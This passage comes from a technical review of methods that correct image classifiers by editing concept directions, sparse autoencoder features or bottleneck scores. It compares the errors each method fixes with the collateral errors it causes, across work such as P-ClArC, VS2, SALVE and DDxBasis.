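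Adding and removing vectors of equal length is the best default because it gives zero asymmetry for a linear head. But it can push one of the edits outside the range of real images. Removing a full unit from this zebra image lowers its projection to 1.6, below any observed value. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a length that keeps both edits within the range, at most 0.6 here, or by using images near the middle of the range.

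Vectors of equal length also aren't equivalent doses in different networks. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, used doses ten times as large for Gemma as for Qwen, whose activations are smaller. Experimenters who compare layers or networks should therefore express the dose relative to the typical length of an activation.

Matching the two edits by the change in a concept score means that both change the concept by the same amount, as measured by the detector, but they may still not be equally strong. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from pictures and compared the change in each concept's measured importance with the fall in the class probability. The two were related, but far from perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.656. Concept bottleneck models allow another rule. *Uncertainty-Aware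 Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* sets each concept it corrects to its annotated value, so the size of the edit depends on how wrong the model was about that concept.

### Controls

Even a meaningless direction can produce an asymmetry, because a large random change often damages a correct prediction whichever way it points. The logit gap then falls for both +δv and −δv, so the second difference is negative. Experimenters can allow for this by comparing the result with the same two edits along random directions of equal length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares each of its directions with ten random vectors at the same positive or negative dose. It also chooses the dose on one half of the questions and tests it mostly on questions from the other half, so that a dose that worked by chance doesn't inflate the result.

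RCAV, an existing test for image classifiers, also uses random directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* applies it to check whether moving along a concept direction consistently raises or lowers a class's probability. RCAV counts only whether the probability goes up or down, so it can't show that one edit has a larger effect than the other.

Reversing the direction is also a useful control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that small positive doses of some concepts improved a language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the sign was reversed, the gains disappeared or became losses, so it is unlikely that just any small disturbance would have helped. The paper calls this result an asymmetry. In the sense used for concept edits, it is one only if the gain disappears or becomes a loss of a different size, because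 a linear head would produce an equal loss.

To test whether the concept names matter, the experimenter permutes the labels, so that changes of the same number and size are applied to the wrong concepts. The experimenter also needs correctly classified images to count the errors the edits introduce and to test the edit that works against the true class. These images should start about as far from the decision threshold as the misclassified ones, or the comparison will repeat the problem with image 7.

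### Three edits to a concept bottleneck

Shi and colleagues provide the most relevant results, because they test additions and removals on the same images and count collateral errors. Their model represents each image as a list of numbers, one for each named concept, using 4,751 concepts for ImageNet and 370 for the bird dataset CUB. A second list describes how strongly each class name relates to the same concepts. To score a class, the model sets negative numbers to zero, multiplies matching entries, and adds the five largest products, after adjusting for the lists' lengths as vectors.

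An object detector labels the concepts present in each image, and these labels determine three kinds of edit:

- *Binary replacement* discards the model's numbers and uses 1 for every labelled concept and 0 for all others.
- *Suppressing unlabelled concepts* keeps the numbers for the labelled concepts and sets all others to zero.
- *Positive addition* increases the number for every labelled concept by 0.5, 1 or 2 times δ, where δ is the 90th percentile of the positive values (6.60 for ImageNet and 2.24 for CUB).

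In the table, "errors corrected" is a percentage of the original errors, and "collateral errors" is a percentage of the originally correct predictions.

| Dataset and edit | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Collateral errors | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no edit | 81.7% | | | |
| Binary replacement | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% | −16,162 |
| Suppress unlabelled | 50.7% | 27.0% | 44.0% | −15,506 |
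| Add 0.5δ | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | +2,660 |
| Add 1δ | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | +1,474 |
| Add 2δ | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | −2,240 |
| CUB, no edit | 76.5% | | | |
| Binary replacement | 58.6% | 54.4% | 40.1% | −1,032 |
| Suppress unlabelled | 52.5% | 12.0% | 35.0% | −1,387 |
| Add 0.5δ | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% | +388 |
| Add 1δ | 77.2% | 61.1% | 17.8% | +44 |
| Add 2δ | 71.7% | 59.4% | 24.5% | −273 |

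The smallest addition works best. On ImageNet, doubling the amount added from 1δ to 2δ corrects hardly any more errors but more than doubles the collateral errors. Someone looking only at the correction rate would have chosen 2δ, even though adding 2δ leaves the classifier worse than before.

For the permutation control, Shi and colleagues shuffled which concepts had 0.5δ added to them, keeping the number of labelled concepts per image and each concept's overall frequency the same. They repeated this with five random seeds. Accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB with the shuffled labels, compared with 87.1% and 83.2% with the real ones, so the benefit depends on which concepts receive the addition.

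Both edits are meant to bring the model closer to the labels. Addition strengthens the concepts that the detector found, and suppression deletes the concepts that it did not find. The edits also differ in strength, since suppression deletes every unlabelled concept at once and has no milder version. The table therefore doesn't show that adding concepts helps and removing the same concepts hurts.

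The labels also favour addition. In a human check of 453 concept–image pairs, 90.7% of the concepts that the detector had marked as present were in the image. The detector had searched each image for only part of the vocabulary. Reviewers also checked concepts it had not searched for but to which the model gave high values, and found 72.9% of them in the image. Addition therefore mostly strengthened concepts that were present, while suppression also removed many that were present.

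The effect of removal depended on which concepts were removed and how the model had been trained. In a comparison of two training methods, Shi and colleagues set to zero only the concepts that the detector had not searched for. In the main model, which had learned to treat all such concepts as absent, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as high as with the best addition. In a second model, which had learned to treat them as unknown, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.9%.

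The gains from both addition and this removal may come from information about the true class in the concept labels. For training images, the detector searched only for concepts associated with the image's true class. If the test labels were produced the same way, as seems likely, they partly reveal the correct class. Shi and colleagues describe removing unsearched concepts as a diagnostic test, not a way to classify new images, and the same caution should apply to the additions. The permutation control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling the labels destroys the class information along with the meaning of the concepts. A fairer test would use a detector that searched every image for the whole vocabulary.

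The model could still have a real asymmetry, because its scoring rule isn't linear. When an edit removes one of the five largest products, the sixth takes its place and offsets part of the loss. Adding to a concept whose product ranks low doesn't raise a class's score until that product enters the top five. It can also lower the score slightly, because the model divides by the length of the image's concept vector. Measuring the asymmetry would require adding and removing the same concept at the same dose.

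Shi and colleagues report a controlled removal of this kind but no matching addition. Deleting the three concepts that contributed most to each ImageNet prediction lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, while deleting three randomly chosen concepts that also supported the prediction lowered it to 47.8%. Removal can also correct errors. The model mistook one image for a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image had no such sign. Setting that concept to zero for the class "barbershop" corrected the prediction.

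### The driveway example

The driveway scene from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, which the ResNet18 originally classified correctly, seems to show a clear asymmetry between adding and removing concepts. One test replaced the road with a building, and the other replaced the building with an airplane. In both, the predicted class changed only when the new concept was added.

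Measured by confidence, however, removing the road had a larger effect in the first test than the addition that followed. The removal lowered the confidence in "driveway" from 69% to 30.5%, a fall of 38.5 points, so the addition can have lowered it by at most another 30.5 points. In the second test, the addition clearly had the larger effect: removing the building raised the confidence slightly, to 70.4%, while adding the airplane changed the prediction to "runway" with 57% confidence.

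In both tests the removal came first, so the addition acted on logits that the removal had already changed. This can be misleading even with a linear head. Suppose the predicted class changes once the logit gap has fallen by 3, and removing the road and adding the building each lower it by 2. Whichever edit comes second will then change the class. Comparing the edits fairly would require testing each one alone and both orders. The experiment also removes one concept, a road, but adds a different one, a building. And it starts from a correct prediction, so it doesn't show which edit is better at correcting mistakes.

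One way to avoid the problem of order is to start from two versions of the same picture, one with the concept and one without it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this for removal. They take the activations of the original image at some layer and replace those in the region of a visual cue, such as a background, with the activations from a version without the cue. Their score is

W = (z(original) − z(after replacement)) / (z(original) − z(without the cue))

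where z is the logit of the class that the network predicts for the original image. A score of 1 means that the edit has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture. They use only cues that the classifier relies on, meaning that removing the cue from the picture lowers this logit by at least a set amount.

Wang and Lu don't define a score for addition, but swapping the two versions gives one. The experimenter starts from the picture without the cue and inserts the original activations in the same region:

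V = (z(after insertion) − z(without the cue)) / (z(original) − z(without the cue))

Both edits swap the same activations, so they are the same size, and neither is applied after the other. If the later layers were linear, V and W would be equal, so any difference between them would come from nonlinearity in those layers.

The layer matters for this comparison. Wang and Lu found that the effect of a cue spreads beyond its original region as the image passes through the network, and that replacing the activations in that region has little effect at later layers. If removing a concept at a late layer has a weak effect, the reason may only be that the edit missed the places where the information had spread.

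## Corrections that hold for many images

CCE needs an image's true class to compute corrective weights. Researchers have that label in experiments, but it isn't available in everyday use. To correct unseen images, engineers therefore have to choose the edit in advance and apply it either to every image or only to images that pass a test that doesn't involve the true class.

With a linear head, adding the same vector to every activation achieves very little, because it changes a class's logit by the same amount for every image, which only amounts to changing the head's biases. Adding a stripes vector to every activation would correct the zebras that the network narrowly mistook for dogs, but the network would then label the dogs it had narrowly recognised as zebras.

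Collateral errors like these matter more when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an edit corrects 40 of the 100 errors. If the edit also spoils 5% of the correct predictions, it causes 45 new errors and leaves the network slightly worse. If the network gets 990 images right, correcting 40% of the errors fixes only four images, and spoiling 0.4% of the correct predictions cancels the gain.

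### Suppressing a shortcut in every image

Many mistakes with a common cause come from a *shortcut*, a cue that accompanies a class in the training data but has nothing to do with what defines the class. An early method for suppressing shortcuts is Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), from a 2022 paper by Christopher Anders and colleagues. It edits the activation at a hidden layer:

a′ = a − [v · (a − a₀)] v

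Here v is a CAV of length 1 for the unwanted cue, or *artifact*, and a₀ is the average activation of images without it. This is the replacement edit from the section on removal, with artifact-free images as the reference. After the edit, the activations of all images have the same projection on v.

P-ClArC's edit is harmless to clean images only if they all already had the projection it gives them. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reactive Model Correction*, using generated pictures of birds in two classes. They added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. In ResNet18, the direction for the box overlapped with features of genuine class 1 birds. P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the box from 12% to 100%, but accuracy on clean images fell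 from 99% to 40%, because the edit also moved genuine class 1 birds towards class 0.

Suppressing more artifacts does more damage. In a second bird dataset, which had ten classes, Bareeva and colleagues placed up to ten background objects in half of the training images of class 0 and in no others. Suppressing all ten directions at once cut ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93% to 4%.

These tests used pattern-based CAVs computed from pairs of images with and without the artifact, which should give unusually good directions. But for reflections on skin photographs, the average cosine similarity between the CAV and the actual change in activation was only 0.62. It was 0.34 when the normal of a linear classifier was used instead.

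### Correcting only under a condition

Bareeva and colleagues reduce the damage by making the edit conditional. They run the network once, check a condition, and apply the edit and rerun the remaining layers only if the condition holds. They tested two conditions, separately and together:

- The network predicts a class that the engineer has linked to the artifact.
- A detector finds the artifact in the image.

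Neither condition requires knowing the true class. For the green box in ResNet18, the first condition leaves accuracy on clean images at 40%, because every genuine class 1 bird that the network recognises also triggers the edit. With the detector, accuracy on clean images returns to 98%, and accuracy on images with the box is 97%.

However, a condition can't make an ineffective edit work. In VGG16, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on images with the box from 27% to 0%. Applying it only when both conditions were met gave 98.8% on clean images and 27.3% on images with the box, the same as the uncorrected network.

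The more realistic test used skin photographs from ISIC2019, in which band-aids, ink marks and reflections tend to accompany certain benign diagnoses. When the network predicted an ordinary mole, for example, the first condition triggered suppression of band-aids and ink marks. Bareeva and colleagues also added a reflection to every image in a copy of the test set. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the added reflections.

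| When the edit applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Always | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| Linked class predicted | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Artifact detected | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

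Without a condition, the edit lowers accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. With the detector, the loss is at most 1.8 points, but the correction also helps less on images with reflections, partly because the detector misses some of them. In ResNet18, accuracy on those images is even lower than without the correction. The predicted-class condition is the only condition that clearly improves accuracy in all three networks when every image has a reflection.

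The conditions mainly protect images that don't contain the artifact. On test images with naturally occurring artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 84% to about 60% with every version of the edit. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 56 such images, but the drop still amounts to 13 or 14 more errors. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a direction can damage valid features even in an image that contains the artifact.

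### Suppressing autoencoder features in CLIP

Sparse autoencoder features allow a more precise choice of what to remove. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP's image encoder. To remove a shortcut, they compared training images with and without it and selected the features that were more active in the images with the shortcut by at least a set threshold. They then set those features to zero for every image.

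They tested this on two standard problems. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to tell men from women without relying on blond hair. In Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the water or land behind them. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where it does worst.

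| Dataset and layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no edit | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| CelebA, layer 7 | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds, no edit | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | 72.0% | 24.6% |

The gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 faces, which would mean the edit corrected a net six. For Waterbirds, suppressing features changed nothing at half of the twelve layers, and at the best layer CLIP still misclassified three quarters of the worst group. These are the best results among several layers and autoencoders, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. Suppressing CLIP's original neurons in the same way had even less effect.

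Worst-group accuracy rose further, to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, when Joseph and colleagues let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. Choosing the threshold requires validation images labeled with both the class and the shortcut, but using the edited model requires neither label.

The method worked better against misleading text. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph, CLIP may classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues used a program to write words on ordinary pictures, compared the activations with and without the words, and set 495 features in the last layer to zero. Accuracy on three collections of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence, which changes the text side of CLIP instead, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections, and the two combined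 reached 73%, 67% and 88%.

Most of the autoencoder's features are of little use for adding concepts. Joseph and colleagues increased 12,000 features of one late layer, one at a time, and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Only 1,322 features strongly shifted the probabilities towards a limited set of words.

### Amplifying what is already active

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use a sparse autoencoder to add rather than remove, and need no labels at all. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), strengthens whichever features are already active in the image. If x is CLIP's activation for the whole image, the method computes its feature values, multiplies them by a constant γ greater than 1, and decodes them. It then subtracts the decoded original values, adds λ times the difference to x, and restores the original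 length of the vector. Before this last step, the result is

x + α(x − b) + αε, with α = λ(γ − 1)

where b is close to the average activation and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Apart from that error, VS2 moves each activation further away from the average image, in the direction in which it already differs.

This makes it possible to work out which errors VS2 can correct. Let g(x) be the similarity to the true class minus the similarity to a wrong class. If the reconstruction is perfect, the new gap has the same sign as

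(1 + α) g(x) − α g(b)

Suppose α = 0.5. If the average image has a gap of −4, a misclassified image with g(x) = −1 becomes correctly classified, since −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. If the average image has a gap of +4, a correctly classified image with g(x) = +1 becomes misclassified, since 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. VS2 therefore corrects mistakes in which CLIP chose a class that it also favours for the average image, and causes mistakes on images that belong to such a class.

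The corrections outnumber the errors they introduce. The table gives accuracy for the smaller of the two CLIP networks. The last two columns show a variant that retrieves similar images and steers towards those with a matching label and away from the rest. The labels are CLIP's predictions in one column and the retrieved images' true labels in the other.

| Dataset | CLIP alone | VS2 | Similar images, guessed labels | Similar images, true labels |
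|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 77.1% | 82.0% |
| CUB | 51.8% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 73.3% |

With the larger network, VS2 gained between 1.1 and 4.1 points on these datasets. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the much larger gains in the last column to choosing the right features, because the features that matter most for rebuilding an activation aren't necessarily those that matter for the class. But steering plain CLIP activations with the same retrieved images reached 81.9% on CIFAR-100 and 80.4% on Tiny-ImageNet with true labels, so most of the gain seems to come from the neighbours rather than the autoencoder.

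VS2 can do harm when the autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the reconstruction error for each image, relative to the activation's distance from the average, and leave the activation unchanged when the error is too large. Like Bareeva and colleagues' conditions, this test needs no true label, but it checks the quality of the edit rather than whether the image needs one.

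### When the true label chooses the direction

*Concept-SAE* gives some of its autoencoder's features fixed meanings, such as "beard". Other models supply the training labels, which record whether each concept is present in a picture and where. To edit an image, the method changes a concept's score, rebuilds the activation at some layer, and runs the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activation.

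The correction experiment used CelebA faces whose gender a ResNet-18 or a Vision Transformer had misclassified. The edits raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men classified as women and lowered them to 0 for women classified as men. Edits to deeper layers worked better in the Vision Transformer, while edits to both early and late layers gave strong corrections in ResNet-18. The paper plots these results by layer but gives no totals in the text.

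The true label determines the direction of every edit here, so the procedure can't run on an unlabelled face. Raising the beard score for everyone would help the misclassified men but also push correctly classified women towards "male". The experiment used only misclassified faces, so it doesn't measure the effect on correctly classified ones. The paper's large accuracy gains on adversarial examples come from retraining the network's layers, not from editing concepts.

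Without the label, the entropy of the concept scores might help identify misclassified images. Entropy is highest when scores are near 0.5. In the last ResNet-18 layer tested on CelebA, it averaged 0.289 for misclassified faces and 0.249 for correctly classified ones. A threshold could flag high-entropy faces for review, but it wouldn't show whether to add or remove the beard concept. The paper tested such a threshold only for detecting adversarial images.

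### Permanent changes to the weights

All the edits so far run every time the classifier processes an image. *SALVE*, by contrast, changes the classifier's weights once. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the final layer and looks for features that are consistently active in a class. To strengthen or weaken feature l, he changes the final layer's weight for class i and activation entry j to

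w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

where cⱼ is entry j of the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength of the edit. A plus sign strengthens the feature and a minus sign weakens it.

The multiplier is the same for every class, so the edit is equivalent to multiplying each entry of every activation by a fixed factor. This isn't the same as adding a concept. In the first zebra example, the activation was (1, 3), the stripes direction was (0.8, 0.6) and the logit gap was 2a₁ − a₂ = −1. Adding one unit of stripes raises the gap to 0. Strengthening stripes with α = 1 multiplies the two entries by 1.8 and 1.6, which gives

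2 × 1.8 − 1.6 × 3 = −1.2

The error gets worse because multiplication mostly amplifies the second entry, which was already large and favours the dog. The formula is also asymmetric, since a multiplier can't fall below zero but can rise without limit.

Flovik tested the method mainly on a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Weakening the main feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. For a picture of a church and a golf ball, either weakening the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball". An existing weight-editing method and ordinary activation steering suppressed whole classes about equally well.

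These experiments show control over a class but not repair, since making a network unable to recognise churches deliberately causes errors. The closest thing to a repair involves a feature for towers, which is active for both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Strengthening this feature raised accuracy on petrol pumps but slightly lowered it on chainsaws, an unrelated class. Weakening it had the opposite effects. Accuracy on churches hardly changed either way.

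Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, edit classes instead of named concepts. Training a general-purpose network further on a particular task, known as *fine-tuning*, moves the activations of each class. A *class vector* is the average shift for class c:

κ_c = average activation of class c after fine-tuning − average before

Subtracting κ for one class and adding κ for another should make the network treat images of the first class as images of the second. Kim and Do either add the resulting vector to the activation at the end of the encoder or train a few encoder layers to produce the same shift. The training makes the edit permanent, and for some tasks it takes under 1.5 seconds and needs only one labelled image.

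Kim and Do limit unintended errors by shifting an activation only if its cosine similarity to the edited class's average activation is above a threshold. They measure side effects by making classifiers forget a chosen class.

| Dataset | Forgotten class, before and after | Other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 99.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 99.5% |
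| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.6% → 0.0% | 99.2% → 98.6% |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 99.3% → 28.2% | 96.8% → 94.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 73.5% → 13.5% | 82.3% → 78.1% |

Random vectors had almost no effect on the chosen class, but on EuroSAT, RESISC45 and DTD they lowered accuracy on the other classes by 17 to 31 points. The class vectors are therefore much more precise than random ones.

Forgetting a class is easier than correcting errors, though, because forgetting requires the same edit for every image of the class. One error that motivated Kim and Do was a bus in snow that a classifier labelled as a snowplough. If the encoder places this bus among the snowploughs, a similarity test for buses may not trigger the edit. A similarity test for snowploughs would trigger it, but would also trigger it for real snowploughs. The test needs other information to tell the two apart, and if the classifier's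 activation had captured that information clearly, the mistake might not have occurred.

### Deleting and replacing concepts in a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model makes corrections easier to follow, because it computes the prediction directly from concept scores. If sᵢ is the score for concept i, the logit for class k is

zₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ sᵢ + bₖ

Changing concept i's score from sᵢ to sᵢ′ changes the logit gap by (W_true,ᵢ − W_wrong,ᵢ)(sᵢ′ − sᵢ). An expert can correct the prediction for one image by entering the right score. The obvious way to correct the model for all images is to delete a misleading concept by setting its score to zero in each one.

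Deleting a concept can create a new bias. Suppose a skin-photograph classifier gives rulers a weight of 4 in favor of "melanoma" over "mole", and the average ruler score is 0.5. Deleting the ruler concept lowers melanoma's lead by 2 on average, so the model will miss some melanomas. Replacing every ruler score with 0.5 also stops differences in ruler score from affecting the predictions, but leaves the average lead unchanged.

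Deletion may also leave most of the shortcut in place. *DDxBasis* demonstrates this with a bottleneck of 144 concepts learned without concept labels, 12 at each of the encoder's 12 layers. In the training data, 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions had a green dot drawn on them. Moving the dots to the other lesions in the test images lowered balanced accuracy by 25.1 points. Each concept carried less than 10% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, so deleting any one of them would have left more than 90% of that evidence. It took 12 concepts, one from each layer, to account for 80%. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* follows deletion with retraining.

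*DDxBasis* instead groups the concepts into four to six *axes*. Each axis contrasts two groups of diagnoses, and the evidence from all axes plus a constant for each class equals the logits. One side of one axis carried 83% of the dot's evidence. Replacing that axis's evidence with its training average and readjusting the class constants on validation images raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0% on images with moved dots, and by 1.6 points on images without dots. With a smaller, less consistent dot, the gains were 5.2 and 1.2 points.

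This correction doesn't require knowing the true class of the test image. But finding the right axis requires someone to know about the dot and show the model the same images with and without it. The correction is also incomplete, since a model trained without dots scored higher, at 84.9%, on the test with moved dots. The axes also revealed a real shortcut in chest X-rays, the position from which the X-ray was taken, but the paper leaves correcting it to better data and retraining.

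### One axis or two dozen concepts

Another correction from *DDxBasis*, mentioned in the first section, uses each image's true class to replace the evidence from the most misleading axis. It measures how much a perfectly informed person could gain from one correction per image. The same procedure can replace individual concepts instead, starting with the most misleading one. The table gives balanced accuracy on validation images.

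| Dataset | No correction | One concept | One axis | 24 concepts | Concepts needed to match one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 82.3% | 85.1% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 12 |
| Stained blood cells | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 24 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 75.3% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 24 |
| Bone marrow cells | 83.9% | 85.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 12 |

Correcting one axis saves the person work, but it changes more concepts at once than the number it matches in the last column. The 144 concepts are divided into six axes for skin and bone marrow, an average of 24 concepts per axis, and into four axes for the two sets of blood cells, an average of 36.

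The replacement also supplies part of the answer, because the average evidence for the true class tends to favour that class. If someone entered a wrong diagnosis, the same edit would push the prediction towards it. The experiment is still useful when the diagnosis is unknown, because it shows that one group of concepts accounts for much of the error in many images. In all 96 errors on stained blood cells, the axis that tracks cell maturity contributed most to the wrong answer. A laboratory could send cells near a boundary on that axis to a specialist instead of correcting them automatically.

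### The methods compared

The figures below come from different networks, datasets and measures, so they show what kind of evidence supports each method but can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the papers report only accuracy before and after the edit, which doesn't show separately how many errors the edit fixed and how many it caused.

| Method | What it edits | Adds or removes | Labels needed | Errors fixed | Errors caused |
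|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC on every image | Hidden layer | Removes | Images with and without the artifact | VGG16 with added reflections: +37 points | Clean skin images: −16 to −34 points |
| ClArC when a linked class is predicted | Hidden layer | Removes | The same, plus the classes linked to each artifact | Added reflections: +8 to +28 points | Clean skin images: 0 to −7 points |
| Suppressing CLIP features | One layer of the image encoder | Removes | Images with and without the shortcut, and class labels for tuning | CelebA worst group: +3 points; misleading text: +4 to +25 points | ImageNet, after the edit against text: −0.7 points |
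| VS2 | Activation for the whole image | Adds | None | Net gain of 0.9 to 4.1 points on three datasets | Included in the net gain |
| Concept-SAE | Various layers | Both | Concept labels, and the true class of each image | Misclassified CelebA faces, no totals in the text | Not measured |
| SALVE | Weights of the final layer | Both | Class labels, to choose features | Some petrol pumps | Slightly lower accuracy on chainsaws |
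| Class vectors | End of the encoder, or weights of a few encoder layers | Both | Labelled images of the class | Tested here by forgetting a class, not by fixing errors | Other classes: −0.1 to −4.2 points |
| DDxBasis, removing an axis | Evidence just before the logits | Replaces with the training average | Images with and without the dot, and class labels for adjustment | Moved dots: +5 to +20 points | No net loss on images without dots |
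| DDxBasis, correcting an axis | Evidence just before the logits | Replaces with the true class's average | True class of every image | Skin lesions: +12.5 points net | Included in the net gain |
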